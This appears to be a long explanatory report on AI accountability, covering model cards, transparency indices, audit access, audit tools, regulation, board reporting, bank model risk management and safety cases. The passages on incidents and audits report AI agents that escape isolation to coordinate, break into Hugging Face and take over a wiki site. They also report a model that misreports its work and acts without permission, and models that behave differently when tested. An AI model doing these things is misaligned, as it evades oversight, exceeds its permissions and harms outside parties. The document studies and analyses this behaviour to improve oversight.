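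Liang and colleagues also tested whether better cards affect how much people use a model. A Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had a short card or none, spending about 40 minutes on each. The researchers compared these models' downloads in the three weeks before and after with those of 92 similar models. Downloads rose moderately for the models with new cards. This gives developers a commercial reason to write cards, but more downloads don't mean that people chose more suitable models.

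*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), a smaller study, examined 100 cards from the same website and found architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements in over 90% of them. About 60% covered uses for which the model is unsuitable, but only about 20% discussed interpretability. The two studies chose and coded their cards differently, so the higher figure for evaluation is not good evidence that cards have improved.

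### A 17-point fall in the Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers the large companies from which a lender might rent a model. It gives a company one point for each of 100 subjects, such as training data, risk tests and usage policies, on which the company publicly discloses enough. The 2025 index scored 13 companies, and the average score fell to 41 from 58 the year before.

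Not all of this fall reflects companies becoming more secretive, because Wan and colleagues also changed the test. They replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, revised 36, and kept only nine the same. The group of companies also changed, and the four scored for the first time (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged only about 22 points. Among the nine companies in both editions, seven scored lower and two higher, and the average fall was only five or six points, though the changes to the indicators affect this comparison too.

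Lower participation may also explain part of the fall. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies it contacted submitted their own reports, down from 74% in 2024. The researchers searched for public information on the rest. Companies that write their own reports can disclose facts that no outsider could find, and they scored about twice as high on average. But refusing to write a report may be a sign of secrecy, so it would be wrong to correct fully for lower participation.

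Some disclosures clearly got worse. AI21 Labs said in 2024 that it trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens, but in 2025 it gave no figure for its new model. OpenAI stopped naming the company that supplied its computing power. Meta named the type of chips it used but no longer gave the number. These comparisons use indicators that did not change, so they are better evidence of a decline than the 17-point drop.

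Google justified withholding exact figures for computing power by arguing that they could reveal trade secrets and help attackers reverse-engineer its models. Wan and colleagues reply that companies can choose to be open, since IBM scored 95 and disclosed everything the index covers about data, computing power and other resources. IBM's example shows that openness is possible, but not that Google could be as open with as little risk. IBM put the total cost of its model at $10 million and may have had fewer secrets to protect.

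For the lender, individual indicators are more useful than the total score. Six of the 13 companies did not disclose how they version and retire models, so a customer might not know when its assistant would change. Twelve published tests of what their models can do, but none adequately disclosed how far the test questions overlapped with the training data. A model trained on the questions can score well without being any better at answering the lender's applicants. The index also measures only disclosure, so a dangerous model could score highly if its developer fully described the dangers.

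### A snapshot by an interested party

Even a complete card has two weaknesses. Its author usually wants people to use the model, and its contents may be out of date by the time someone reads them. Smith and colleagues warn that static documents describe a system at one moment, while the system keeps changing.

The index offers some support for the first point. Twelve companies released tests of their models' abilities, but only four tested the risks before release and published the results when the model came out. Wan and colleagues suggest that good results help to sell a model, while reporting risks could expose a company to lawsuits. Both groups of figures fit this explanation, although some companies may have published no risk results because they never ran the tests.

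Golpayegani and colleagues propose *AI Cards*, which combine a visual summary with a version that computers can read. The summary has nine parts:

- general information
- intended use
- key components
- data processing
- human involvement
- risks
- quality
- planned changes
- regulations and certificates.

The machine-readable version stores the information as linked statements. For the scoring model, one statement could link version 3.2 to the risk that it refuses too many young applicants, and another could link that risk to its countermeasure, a review by a loan officer. A regulator could then search hundreds of cards for discrimination risks that have no countermeasure. When the lender replaces a countermeasure, it can update the statement about it without rewriting the document.

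This would make checking faster, but the entries could still be false. Golpayegani and colleagues think that the format's formal logic can help ensure that information is complete, correct and verifiable. It can detect a missing entry or a contradiction between two entries, but not that the loan officers approve every refusal without looking at it.

The evidence that people would find the cards useful is also limited. In a survey of 23 students of law, data protection and AI, some of whom held senior jobs, the format scored 66 out of 100 for usability. The students had seen a presentation about the cards and an imaginary example, but had not maintained a card for a real system. They agreed only mildly that users would need technical help. The design predates the final text of the AI Act, so a lender would have to check it against the current Annex IV.

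Versioning addresses outdated information more directly. Examiners may need old versions of the scoring model anyway, so the lender can store each version with its card and record the version number with every decision. Someone who challenges a refusal from March will then get the card for the model used at the time. The AI Act also requires providers to keep the technical file up to date, but Golpayegani and colleagues note that it is hard to tell which changes are substantial enough to require a new compliance assessment.

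A model card needs more than a version number, because its figures can become wrong while the model stays the same. If the lender stops phoning customers with arrears, for example, the accuracy figure for version 3.2 will no longer hold. The card should therefore list the conditions its figures depend on, and anyone who changes one of those conditions should have to tell the developers.

Whoever writes the documentation has an interest in the results, even with a better format and a version number, so someone else has to be able to repeat the tests. Only AI21 Labs and IBM published the code and prompts that outsiders would need to reproduce their tests of abilities, and only IBM did so for risks. Five companies named the outside parties they had hired to evaluate risks, which is useful, but each company still chose its own evaluators. An outsider could recalculate the scoring model's refusal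 rates by age from the lender's stored records. The lender would have to provide the model and the records of borrowers who repaid, including their ages, and the outsider would need some way to confirm that no records were missing.

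## Audits and the access they need

An *evaluation* measures some property of a system, as an outsider would by recalculating the lender's refusal rates by age. *Verification* checks whether a particular claim is true, such as the lender's statement that a loan officer reviews every refusal. An audit usually needs both. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit's purpose as assuring others that an organisation's claims are accurate or that it meets a standard. To turn the evaluation of refusal rates into an audit, the outsider would have to compare the rates with a standard such as discrimination law, check that no records were missing, and report a finding.

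Audits also differ in who conducts them.

| Type | Example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | A team at the lender that did not build the scoring model | Can see almost everything and step in before launch | Shares its employer's interests |
| Second-party | The lender examining its supplier under their contract | Can make the purchase depend on the answers | Sees only what the contract allows |
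| Independent (third-party) | An outside firm, a researcher or a regulator | Has no stake in the product's success | Often sees only outputs, and may depend on the company for access or fees |

Some auditors are more independent than others. If the lender pays an outside firm and can choose another one next year, the firm has a reason to be lenient. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, warn that companies can shop around for lenient auditors, making audits steadily less rigorous. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before taking a job at a company they have audited. These rules would help, but companies would still choose their own auditors.

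### An internal audit, stage by stage

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* sets out the best-known procedure for an internal audit. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), most of whom worked at Google, illustrate it with two imaginary products. One is a photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile, and the other is a tool that screens reports of child abuse. The audit has five stages:

1. Scoping. The auditors establish what the product is for and which principles it must meet. They write an ethical review and an assessment of its effects on society, and have little contact with the system itself.
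2. Mapping. They record who built which part, interview those people, and begin a list of possible failures. For the screening tool, a false alarm could separate a family, and a missed case could leave a child injured or dead.
3. Collecting documents. They check that the developers have supplied everything on a list, including model cards and datasheets. If a document is missing, they can make the developers write it. For the photo booth, the datasheet shows that 77.8% of the people in the training pictures are 45 or younger.
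4. Testing. They try to make the system fail in the ways they listed, then rank each risk by its likelihood and severity.
5. Reflection. They compare the results with the principles from the first stage and agree on a plan for repairs with the developers. A summary report and a file of all the documents let others reconstruct the main decisions.

The photo booth could go ahead if it were retrained on more varied faces and asked customers for permission on screen. The screening tool might have to be stopped. An outside audit usually comes too late to inform such decisions because it tends to start after the product has reached the public.

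Interviews would probably be the most valuable part of the audit at the lender. The staff who phone customers with old arrears could tell the auditors about the calls, which no test of the scoring model would reveal. But Raji and colleagues describe interviews with people close to the development process, so the lender's auditors would have to interview a wider group than the procedure suggests.

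The procedure's main weakness is that the auditors test the product against principles the company chose. Raji and colleagues leave open how close the results for different groups must be to be acceptable. A company could therefore follow all five stages and approve a product that a regulator would reject. Both products are imaginary, so they show how the procedure works but not how many problems it catches.

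### The argument against black-box audits

Outside auditors have a different problem, which is how much the company lets them see. Casper and colleagues distinguish five kinds of access.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Test questions and attacks that use trial and error |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each next token | Attacks guided by that information |
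| De facto white-box | Permission to run any analysis on the developer's servers, without copying the weights | Nearly everything that full access allows |
| White-box | Weights, activations and the ability to train the model further | Stronger attacks, study of the internals, searches for dormant abilities |
| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, internal test results, details of how people use the system | Better choice of tests, and tracing a problem to its cause |

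Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A rigorous audit should find rare and hidden failures, and give some grounds for believing that others are absent.
2. An auditor with black-box access learns only from the inputs they try, which are a tiny fraction of all possible inputs.
3. White-box access helps to find failures that such testing would miss, and outside-the-box access shows where to look.
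4. Developers can give both kinds of access without adding much to the risk of leaks they already accept.
5. Therefore, rigorous audits need white-box and outside-the-box access.

The limits of testing by trial are partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose an auditor puts 1,000 questions to the lender's assistant and finds no failures. If the questions are independent of each other and representative of what applicants ask, the highest failure rate p that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence satisfies

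(1 − p)^1000 = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 0.003, or 0.3%. At that rate, an assistant with 100,000 conversations a month would fail 300 times a month. The clean result can't rule this out.

Rare faults are much harder to catch. If the assistant reveals another customer's file on one input in 100,000, the chance that 1,000 tests will include such an input is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^1000 ≈ 0.01

or about 1%. The auditor would need about 300,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing the fault once. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, in which case even a very large sample could mislead.

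However, auditors don't have to choose questions at random. An auditor who suspects a leak can ask about customers with similar names, and may find in twenty attempts what thousands of random questions would miss. The arithmetic therefore limits what a clean result can prove, but it doesn't show that auditors need the model's weights to find a fault.

Casper and colleagues describe what white-box methods let an auditor do. With the weights, an auditor can calculate which changes to an input push the model towards a failure instead of guessing. Researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 this way, by working them out on open models and then using them on the closed ones. An auditor who may also train the model can find out which abilities the developer has hidden rather than removed, because a small number of harmful examples can undo most of a language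 model's safety training.

Casper and colleagues also claim that looking inside a model can show that a fault is absent. Suppose an auditor worries that a chatbot flatters users by agreeing with their politics. If no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether a user was conservative or liberal, the model would have no basis for treating the two groups differently. This would be strong evidence, but it is hard to get because one classifier failing doesn't show that every classifier would fail.

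The AuditBench experiments are newer evidence against the claim that auditors find more with white-box access, since the most helpful tools did not use the models' internals. But two of those tools let the auditing agent set the first words of the model's answer or have the model continue raw text, which an ordinary customer may not be able to do. Some of the benefit of deeper access may therefore come from greater control over how the model is prompted.

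The case for outside-the-box access is stronger. The lender's phone calls are in neither the weights nor the outputs of the scoring model, so auditors can learn about them only from records or staff. Developers also know things about their models that auditors would take a long time to discover. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined one of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic said afterwards that it could have helped the auditors find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their approach.

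Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that black-box access is the minimum needed for an informative audit. It works whatever is inside the model, carries less risk than deeper access, and shows how the system would behave. This is compatible with the argument of Casper and colleagues, since the minimum may still be too little for a rigorous audit. Black-box access is enough for some questions. To find out whether the scoring model refuses young applicants more often, a regulator can run the model on their data and count the refusals, without access to its weights.

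### Trade secrets, security and competence

Developers object that auditors could leak trade secrets. According to Casper and colleagues, Google told the EU in 2021 that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues answer that other industries already manage the risk of leaks. Financial auditors sign confidentiality agreements and face penalties for breaking them. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs over 300 inspectors, who examine nuclear facilities on site. AI companies also regularly recruit researchers from their competitors, and those researchers may bring more useful knowledge with them than an auditor would leak.

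Security is a more serious objection, because someone who stole the weights could run the model without its safeguards. Auditors could work on the developer's premises, in a room that the weights never leave, or remotely through a structured interface. In one design, they develop their tests on a mock version of the model and then submit them to run on the real one. The interface must be designed carefully, because some results that seem harmless would let an auditor reconstruct the weights. Casper and colleagues say that combining flexibility with security is still an open research problem, so on-site access seems safer for the most dangerous models. A confidentiality agreement is probably enough for the lender's scoring model, which is of little use to a thief.

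Neither arrangement helps if auditors don't know how to use the access. Casper and colleagues accept that the tools for studying large models lag behind what auditors need, and that searching for problems may yield little for the effort. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor hire specialists for parts of the work. They could supply skills the lead auditor lacks, but only where the methods already exist.

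Several co-authors of both papers work for organisations that test AI models, including Apollo Research, and would benefit from wider access and more demand for audits. This doesn't make their arguments less sound, but it is a reason for some caution about their estimates of cost and feasibility.

### How much confidence an audit gives

Casper and colleagues want auditors to disclose what access they had in every audit. Brundage and colleagues develop this idea into four levels of assurance for the companies that build the most capable models.

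| Level | Typical length | Access | Feasibility in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Outputs and written reasoning of several versions, with some safety filters off, and a few internal documents | Pilots had taken place |
| 2, moderate | Months at least | Some internals, samples of training logs, computing records, past incidents, staff interviews | Expected by mid-2026 |
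| 3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models and authority to examine any concern | Not yet feasible |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Full understanding of the company's systems, hardware and management | Not yet feasible |

Audits at the two lower levels can detect honest mistakes but are less likely to detect fraud. At level 2, auditors repeat some of the company's tests to see whether it ran them as described, and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. They could rule out serious deception by the company only at level 4.

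An accurate audit can still mislead if the system in use differs from the one examined. The assistant's supplier might have an excellent report on its best-known model but rent the lender a cheaper, unaudited version, or it might connect the audited model to a new tool a week later. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and want the finding to lapse when those conditions change. They also argue that an audit of a company that builds on someone else's model is fully credible only if the underlying model has been audited too. An auditor of the lender could test the assistant's answers about refusals, but would have to take much else on trust.

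### The tools that auditors lack

Access and skill are of limited use without tools. Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, catalogued 390 tools for AI audits and interviewed 35 people who conduct audits or build such tools. They counted the tools by audit stage, and some tools serve more than one stage.

| Stage | Tools |
|---|---|
| Setting standards | 184 |
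| Measuring and explaining performance | 116 |
| Discovering harms | 43 |
| Collecting data independently | 42 |
| Campaigning for change after an audit | 13 |
| Getting access through the company | 12 |
| Communicating results | 2 |

Auditors have many statements of principle and many ways to calculate fairness, but little help getting data or acting on the results. Only 8% of the tools for setting standards included any code or data. The most popular performance tool on GitHub was SHAP, whose attributions can mislead even experts.

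Poor access to data was among auditors' most common complaints. Companies had built three-quarters of the tools that give access through the company, and some auditors feared that such tools would show them only what the company wanted them to see. Auditors often had to say in advance what they planned to test before they could get access. Those who collected data independently risked retaliation. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers who were studying its advertising with data donated by users. American auditors also worried about a computer fraud law, because it was unclear whether breaking a website's terms of use could be a crime.

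Auditors who get data still have to work out what it means. A government auditor told Ojewale and colleagues that 90% of the work was figuring out what the tables and columns meant and whether it made sense to combine them. The researchers found no tools made for this part of an audit. A regulator who receives the lender's loan records will have the same difficulty if the lender doesn't explain, for instance, whether "closed" means the customer repaid the loan or the lender wrote it off.

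The catalogue covers tools found up to September 2023, so its counts are out of date, and nearly all the tools are English-language and Western. The interviewees came mostly from the researchers' own networks. The finding that auditors lack access to data is still credible, because auditors at companies, universities and campaign groups all described the problem.

### When internal evidence makes a report worse

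Even auditors who get internal evidence may use it badly. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, Yoo (2026) tested this with a small language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, as the auditor. The model wrote ten reports on the issues in each of 60 passages from laws and other AI policy documents, for 600 reports in total. Only the accompanying evidence differed among the ten reports on a passage.

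In some versions, the evidence consisted of notes on the text, such as key sentences and possible issues. In others, it came from the internals of another small model that had processed the passage, and included labelled features from a sparse autoencoder. A hybrid version combined both kinds. As a control, Yoo also gave the auditor internal evidence from a different passage without telling it. Human reviewers scored the reports from four of the ten versions on a scale of 1 to 5. Higher scores are better, except on misuse of evidence.

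| Evidence | Correctness | Grounding in the passage | Usefulness | Misuse of evidence | Citations per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes on the text | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 | 3.87 |
| Internal evidence | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 | 10.13 |
| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 | not given |
| Internal evidence from another passage | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 | 9.65 |

Internal evidence more than doubled the number of citations but made the reports less grounded and less useful. The auditor cited evidence from the wrong passage almost as often as evidence from the right one. In 39 of the 60 control reports, the auditor was mostly correct about the passage but seriously misused the evidence, and in only three of those 39 did it warn that the evidence was weak. A regulator who checked only the conclusions would have accepted many of these reports.

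The combined version scored highest for usefulness, but it contained about seven times as many pieces of evidence as the notes alone, so the improvement may come from the amount or variety of evidence. Internal evidence also had little chance to help in this task, because the answers were in the passage. It might help more in an audit that looks for a hidden objective in a model. Yoo used small models and no human auditors, so the experiment can't show how often professionals would make the same mistake.

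A regulator could also use this control outside the experiment. Before relying on an audit firm, she could give it a file that includes some evidence from an unrelated case. If the firm's report cites that evidence in support of its findings, she should doubt the firm's other citations too.

### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. METR then carried out an audit that depended on records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), it reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

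Establishing this required records of what the agents had done and written at the time, which nobody could have obtained by sending the model new prompts. With those records, the investigators could trace a failure that had already happened instead of using a sample to estimate how often a rare failure occurs.

METR also concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation scored them, and less to steal the answers. This finding is less certain than the counts because investigators have to infer motives from what agents did and wrote, and a model's written reasoning may not match what caused its actions. An investigation of one incident also cannot show how often other agents would do the same.

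Any such investigation also depends on getting all the relevant records. Brundage and colleagues call this the completeness problem, and it is especially hard to solve when the company under examination supplies the evidence. In 2024 Casper and colleagues noted that METR had a close relationship with both OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the details were not public. This is a reason for investigators to publish their terms of access and any payments with their findings, though it is not evidence that METR was lenient in 2026.

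### Who may or must audit

Some laws already require audits of particular uses of AI. New York City requires bias audits of automated tools for employment decisions. Yoo cites critics of this law, who found that formal reports can be weak when the criteria are vague. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to pay for independent audits every year. The EU AI Act doesn't require an outside audit of the lender's scoring model, because providers of credit-scoring models assess their own compliance.

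The EU can directly investigate general-purpose models, such as the one behind the assistant. Article 92 of the AI Act allows the European Commission's AI Office to evaluate a model if the supplier's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or if it needs to investigate risks on a European scale. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access through an interface or other technical means, including to source code. It can fine a supplier that refuses. The AI Office is not required to carry out these evaluations, so a model can be on the market for years without one.

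The newest US commitments are voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press (2026) describes it as an agreement to "self-police", and nobody can enforce it in court. Anthropic has separately committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Embedded evaluators could see decisions as the company makes them, which an auditor who arrives after a release can't do. Their value will depend on whether they can choose what to examine and publish their findings without the company's approval.

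The US government also evaluates models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has tested models before release together with Britain's AI Security Institute. According to Brundage and colleagues, this work identified safety problems that the developers then fixed. Outside testing can therefore improve a product, but such an evaluation gives no assurance about the company as a whole.

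NIST has long tested products whose makers want to keep them secret. In its Face Recognition Vendor Test, which Ojewale and colleagues list among the tools for access, companies submit their software and NIST runs it on its own collection of images. The companies don't have to publish their code, and they can't tune the software to the test images because they never see them. A financial regulator could test credit-scoring models similarly, by running each lender's model on the same confidential set of past applications. The regulator would still need separate evidence that lenders use the models they submit on their customers.

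## Reports for executives and boards

An audit finding changes nothing at the lender until someone with the authority to do so acts on it. Developers can fix small problems themselves, but larger ones go to the executives, and the largest go to the board of directors, which may meet six times a year and spend twenty minutes on AI. Reports to executives and directors have to be short, and the best way to decide what to include is to start from the decisions they can make.

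| Decision | Example at the lender | What the report must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Let the assistant answer questions about refusals | Test results, their limits, and the harm a wrong answer could do |
| Limit | Keep the scoring model to loans of up to €20,000 | Which loans the training data covered |
| Pause | Switch off the assistant's access to customer files | What happened, how often, and what customers lose in the meantime |
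| Fund a repair | Pay for a small trial with applicants the model would refuse | The cost, and what the trial would settle |
| Accept a risk | Keep the assistant although it sometimes gives wrong opening hours | The size of the risk, who bears it, and when the acceptance expires |
| Notify an authority | Report that the assistant showed one customer another's file | Whose data it was, and when staff first knew |

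If an item has no bearing on any of these decisions, it can usually stay in the technical file.

### Six thousand possible failures

Suppose the executives want to open the assistant to all customers, which would mean two million conversations a year. The assistant has answered 1,000 test questions without a failure, a result compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.3%. The executives could therefore tell the board that up to

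0.003 × 2,000,000 = 6,000

conversations might fail each year. A director could easily take this for a forecast. It is a ceiling, and the board needs to see several things beside it:

- The testers saw no failures at all. The true number may be far below 6,000, which is only the most that the test can't rule out at 95% confidence.
- The test questions must resemble what customers ask. Even if they do, the failures may cluster. If 5% of conversations concern refusals, only about 50 of the test questions did, and 50 clean answers rule out only failure rates above 5.8% for that subject. Nearly all of the 6,000 failures could therefore fall on refused applicants.
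- The people who graded the answers must have noticed every failure. If they would miss one in five, the ceiling rises to about 7,500.
- The result applies to the version they tested, with the instructions and tools it had then.
- A wrong opening time and a leaked customer file each count as one failure.

The board can also ask how much testing a lower ceiling would require. To bring it down to about 600, the lender would need roughly 10,000 test questions without a failure.

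Many companies reduce such results to a red, amber or green label. Suppose the lender uses green for a measured failure rate below 0.1%, amber for 0.1% to 1% and red for anything higher. Three possible tests would then get the following labels.

| Test | Measured rate | Label | Ceiling at 95% confidence | Failures a year at the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 questions, no failures | 0% | Green | 5.8% | 116,000 |
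| 1,000 questions, no failures | 0% | Green | 0.3% | 6,000 |
| 10,000 questions, 12 failures | 0.12% | Amber | 0.19% | 3,900 |

The amber result gives the board the strongest assurance of the three. A manager could get a green label by testing less, and a director who saw only the colours wouldn't know. Colours can still help readers find the right page, but the number of tests and the ceiling should appear next to them.

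### Model risk management at banks

Banks have the most developed system for keeping track of models. The American guidance SR 11-7 shaped that system from 2011 until 17 April 2026, when the Federal Reserve and two other banking agencies replaced the guidance with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

Banks start with an inventory of every model in use or under development. They then rank the models by *materiality*, which combines a model's exposure (how much business depends on it) with its purpose. The lender's scoring model would rank high because it affects every loan. A model that predicts how many staff the call centre needs would rank low. The lender might only record it and watch for changes that would make it important, such as a plan to use its predictions to decide which customers get a call.

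An inventory also helps a bank see risks that several models share. If the lender sets credit limits with a second model trained on the same loans as the first, both models depend on data from years when staff phoned customers in arrears. Stopping the calls would make both less accurate, and separate reports on each model might not show this shared risk.

The next tool is validation, which has three parts. Validators assess whether the model's design makes sense, compare its predictions with what happened, and keep monitoring it as customers and conditions change. Suppose the scoring model predicted that 4% of borrowers would default and 6% did. The validators would have to find out why, and might recommend adjusting or rebuilding the model. If a bank urgently needs a model before validation is complete, the guidance suggests explaining its limitations to the people concerned and restricting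 or closely monitoring its use.

Validation depends on what the Federal Reserve calls "effective challenge". The people who criticise a model need the expertise to understand it, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing to get it changed. A junior analyst at the lender who found the problem with the phone calls, for example, might not have the standing to make the head of lending act on it.

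SR 26-2 is influential, but its reach is narrow. It mainly addresses banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for failing to follow it, although they can still act against unlawful or unsafe practices. It assigns no duties to boards of directors, whereas SR 11-7 made the board and senior management responsible for a bank-wide approach. SR 26-2 also excludes generative AI and agents because they are too new and change too quickly. An American bank with the lender's two systems would therefore get detailed advice on the scoring model, but for the assistant it would only be reminded to let its general risk management determine the controls.

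Its definition of model risk is also about adverse financial consequences. A scoring model that wrongly refuses people who would have repaid may cost a bank little, since it can lend to someone else. The lender should therefore also consider harm to applicants when it sorts its own systems into tiers.

Models that nobody can explain make this approach harder to apply, because validators can't easily judge a design they can't follow. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a Financial Stability Institute paper, addresses this problem for financial regulators and describes explainability as essential for accountability and compliance. Switzerland's financial supervisor had already made explainability a key point for banks in December 2024, according to cdbf.ch's *Explainability of an AI system*.

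Where judging a model's theory is impractical, SR 26-2 lets validators partly compensate by using measures of interpretability or comparing the model with others. The comparison is probably better for a board report. Directors may misread an attribution, as experts do, but they can understand how much accuracy the lender would lose with a simpler model.

Outside banking, companies can use ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. It covers matters such as responsibilities, risk assessment, internal audits and regular reviews by top management. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists it among the standards that inform the company's approach. A certificate shows that a company has a process for managing AI, so a board should not treat it as evidence that a particular system works.

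### Thresholds and the people who act on them

An indicator is useful only if someone must act when it crosses a threshold. The lender could start by agreeing on four such indicators.

| Indicator | Threshold | Owner | Required action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defaults among approved borrowers | One percentage point above the prediction for two months | Head of credit risk | Lower the maximum loan and order a new validation |
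| Refusals that loan officers overturn | Below 1% in a month | Head of lending | Check whether officers are reading the files |
| Cases where the assistant reveals another customer's data | One | Duty manager | Switch off file access and call the data protection officer |
| Changes to the supplier's model | Any | Product manager | Repeat the tests before customers use the new version |

The second indicator has a lower limit because a very low figure may mean that the officers approve whatever the model recommends, even though it looks like a sign of an accurate model. The third allows no failures because the harm is serious and the GDPR generally gives a company 72 hours after it becomes aware of a data breach to notify the authority. If the duty manager waits for the next executive meeting, the lender may miss that deadline.

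Directors have to approve the rule for pausing AI activity before an incident, because they can't approve a pause in the middle of the night. OpenAI adopted such a rule after its agents broke into Hugging Face. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern coming up. If the alert points to a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have another 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

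This rule matters because uncertainty leads to a pause. If staff had to prove a breach before stopping an agent, it could continue for as long as the evidence remained unclear. OpenAI's rule also has drawbacks. Help Net Security reports that monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, and every false alarm that staff can't clear in time interrupts real work. A board should see how often this happens, since managers under deadline pressure may otherwise raise the thresholds without telling anyone.

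### Safety cases

Indicators show that something has changed, but they don't explain why the lender considered the assistant acceptable in the first place. For this, it could write a safety case. As *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) explains, this is an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a particular use of a system is safe enough to go ahead. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. A short one for the assistant might read:

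1. The assistant gives applicants only the reasons that the scoring system supplies. (Evidence: 10,000 test questions.)
2. It can't open another customer's file. (Evidence: an outside firm tried for two weeks and failed.)
3. Staff correct any wrong answer within two days. (Evidence: in a trial, they caught 19 of 20 planted mistakes.)
4. Therefore, the assistant is safe enough to answer questions about refusals for the next six months.

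This format makes it easier to see how much the conclusion depends on each step. If the directors are 95% confident in each of the first three, and the three are independent, they should be only about 86% confident that all of them hold:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.86

They can also see which steps a change would undermine. If the supplier replaces the model, the evidence for the first step no longer applies. The second step may still hold if the lender's own software controls who can open which file.

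A safety case can still omit an important danger. For example, the four steps don't cover an applicant who misses an appeal deadline because the assistant told her to wait. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) say the debate on how to write safety cases for advanced AI is nascent, and they want to rethink its foundations.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, nevertheless argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as in aviation will be hard, because new behaviour emerges at each level of ability. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models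 safer* points out that the guidelines cover only this stage of training, not the use of finished models.

Many of the guidelines are technical, but some would change what leaders see. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists written dissents, an account of the remaining risks, and approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The dissents may be the most valuable to a director, because objections are the first thing to disappear when successive managers shorten a report. Mowshowitz would also require approval from the board and members of the technical staff, so that the decision doesn't rest with one level of management. Staff could approve every run, but a board that meets a few times a year probably couldn't. It could still approve the conditions for a run and read the dissents.

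### How findings reach the top of AI companies

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) adds that a model needs a safety review to move from research to internal use, and another to move from there to outside customers. But it says only that the advisory group and the committee "may" examine the judgements made in these reviews, so a model might pass all three stages without a director looking at it.

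AI developers send high-risk cases to different bodies. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), Anthropic's policy at the time sent them to its board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the normal management structure, while Google DeepMind relied on internal councils. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 around documents it calls Risk Reports. As with the lender's reports, their usefulness depends on whether a bad finding obliges anyone to act.

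A bad finding did lead to action at OpenAI, which in September 2026 cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a planned successor to GPT-6 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal*, in remarks quoted by Mowshowitz, that the new model had become worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI still hopes to train later models from the same base.

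So researchers' concerns reached people who could stop a launch, and they stopped it. But this was a fairly easy test of the reporting chain, because safety and commercial interest both favored stopping. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, so customers already had a strong model, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the new one would not have been good for users. If OpenAI held back a model that customers wanted and a competitor was about to match, that would be stronger evidence that the reporting chain works.

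In a case that went worse, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki site in the spring of the same year. According to The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*, Reuters revealed in September that company officials knew about the takeover but chose not to disclose it. OpenAI later said the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported.

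Here the information had reached people with authority, and the problem was how they classified it. If a company has to disclose security incidents but its managers decide what counts as one, they can comply without telling outsiders anything. The lender has the same problem if staff log the exposure of a customer's file as a "display error", because nobody will think of the 72-hour deadline.

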